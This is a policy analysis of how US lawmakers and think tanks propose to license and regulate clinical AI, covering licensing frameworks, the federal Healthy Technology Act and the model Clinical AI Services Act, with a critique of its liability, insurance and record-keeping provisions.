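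Stricter rules make sense here because a therapist's mistake may leave no scan or blood test to check, and a suicidal patient may have no time for later review. The main objection is that people will talk to a general chatbot instead. In *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute, a think tank in Austin, Texas, opposes prohibition in general on the grounds that people will use medical AI anyway, so the choice is between regulated and unregulated use. The objection has some force in Illinois, because the law restricts services offered as therapy while general chatbots remain easy to reach. But that doesn't mean the state should license an AI therapist before anyone has shown that it is safe.

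### Licensing AI like a clinician

American device law and laws that require human involvement both fit a narrow tool better than an LLM, which may both take a patient's history and adjust medication. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. They propose licensing generative AI much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners.

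Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how licensing AI would work. The AI would first pass competence tests, then complete a supervised "residency" at an approved health system. Its licence would specify which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide whether to allow those tasks, and a board could restrict or revoke the licence if the AI's performance declined.

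The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI had a restricted licence or did higher-risk work, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained more autonomy in lower-risk work. This sensibly ties the developer's liability to how much control it has. But it also leaves clinicians responsible for the most dangerous tasks, so rules would need to give them enough time and information to check the AI's work. Otherwise, they could be blamed for errors they had little chance of preventing.

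*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, applies licensing to autonomous AI. Emanuel and Wachter agree on licensing even though they disagree about whether doctors aided by AI will remain the best form of care.

In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described an AI that provides primary care at a rural clinic with few or no doctors left. It would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients under clinicians' review. It might then receive a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would have to be renewed every year or two. Congress would create an office in the federal health department, funded by developers' fees, to run the scheme, and the office's certificates would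 bind the states.

Bergman argues that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, because the gain from helping existing doctors work faster is limited by how many there are. That gain could still be large. If reviewing AI interviews saved 40% of a doctor's time, as in the guardrailed AMIE test, one doctor could handle two-thirds more patients. A clinic with no doctor would benefit only if a doctor elsewhere reviewed its cases.

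The exam is the weakest part of the proposal, since Bean's study and the NOHARM tests showed that a high score doesn't guarantee that a model is safe or helps the people who use it. The supervised period is a better check, but a few hundred cases can't rule out rare, serious errors, as the Utah figures show. A doctor remains roughly the same person after qualifying, but a company can replace its model overnight, so regular renewal helps only if a major update triggers a new assessment at once.

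Bressman and Bergman both want federal standards because they fear a patchwork of state rules. Bergman also advises hospitals to test AI on their own patients without waiting for Congress. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, as proof that a vendor's good results don't guarantee good results at a particular hospital.

### Two bills to authorise autonomous AI

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs without a human signing the prescription. The state would have to authorise the AI, and the FDA would have to approve or clear it.

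This bill would give AI prescribing a basis in federal law that Utah's temporary waivers lack. But it has no rules on supervision, insurance or who pays for a harmful prescription, so states and courts would have to supply them. FDA clearance of a device also doesn't show that it can manage a patient's medicines over time. The bill has made little visible progress, and in mid-2026 Penn LDI still described federal legislation of this kind only as introduced.

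The Cicero Institute wrote the Clinical AI Services Act as a model for state legislatures and published a second version in August 2026. Under the Act, the company operating the AI would become a new kind of licensed healthcare provider, able to diagnose, order tests and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances. The licence it needs would depend on how independently the AI acts and how urgent the patient's condition is.

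ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act*. Under the draft, new companies would normally start with a two-year provisional licence. To get a full licence, their AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. They would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and, for AI that acts independently or under supervision, a physician as medical director.

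This gives patients more protection than the federal bill, including a recognised duty of care and a company they can sue. Several other provisions work against them:

- Damages for pain and suffering would have a cap while a company is in the provisional scheme and substantially complies with its rules, except for gross negligence or worse. The cap would apply when the least is known about the AI's safety.
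- If the state missed its deadline for a decision, usually 90 days after a complete application, the company would receive a provisional licence automatically for up to 90 days. It would only have to swear that it met the minimum requirements.
- Limits on location or patient numbers would not apply to consenting patients with serious needs, such as a life-threatening illness, if a physician referred them. These patients may have the most to gain from access, but an early error could also harm them most.
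- Regulators could not materially restrict what licensed AI does without the support of two-thirds of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a safety risk.

The insurance may also be too small. The draft's example is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total, although it requires the amount to reflect the number of patients. If a faulty update made the AI miss 20 bleeds and each claim was worth $1 million, a policy of that size would cover only three.

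Evidence could be missing too. The company would have to keep a record of each version of its software for two years, but the rule exempts parts the company can't access, such as another company's LLM, so the record might omit the part that made the mistake. In states that give patients more than two years to sue, the records could also be gone before a patient does so.

The medical director's position is clearer than that of the doctor signing AI reports. The draft states that holding the post does not by itself make the director liable for the AI's output, so the director does not automatically take the blame for a system they may have little control over. This makes the licensed company the obvious party to sue, so adequate insurance and records matter even more.

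Cicero anticipates resistance from doctors in its finding that regulation should not protect the incomes of existing professions. The American Medical Association draft resolution calls for its own model laws, which would stop AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care and prevent independent licences for AI "providers". A blanket ban would be hard to defend for a low-risk task that patients otherwise can't get done. The objection to AI replacing physicians is stronger against the Clinical AI Services Act, which would presume AI services authorised unless someone identified a specific safety risk. That wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who doubt a service's safety, because a new service has little data.

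The model act has not advanced far. ALEC lists 74 model policies approved at its 2026 annual meeting, and the act is not among those on health or technology. In March 2026, a committee chair in Iowa introduced *House Study Bill 766*, which would license the same category of provider. *HSB 766* (2026), a page on the bill tracker FastDemocracy, shows the bill going to a subcommittee on 18 March, with no vote recorded by April. Seven states were still in session when Manatt Health published *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care*, and Iowa was not one of them. Manatt Health expected most bills outside those seven states to fail.
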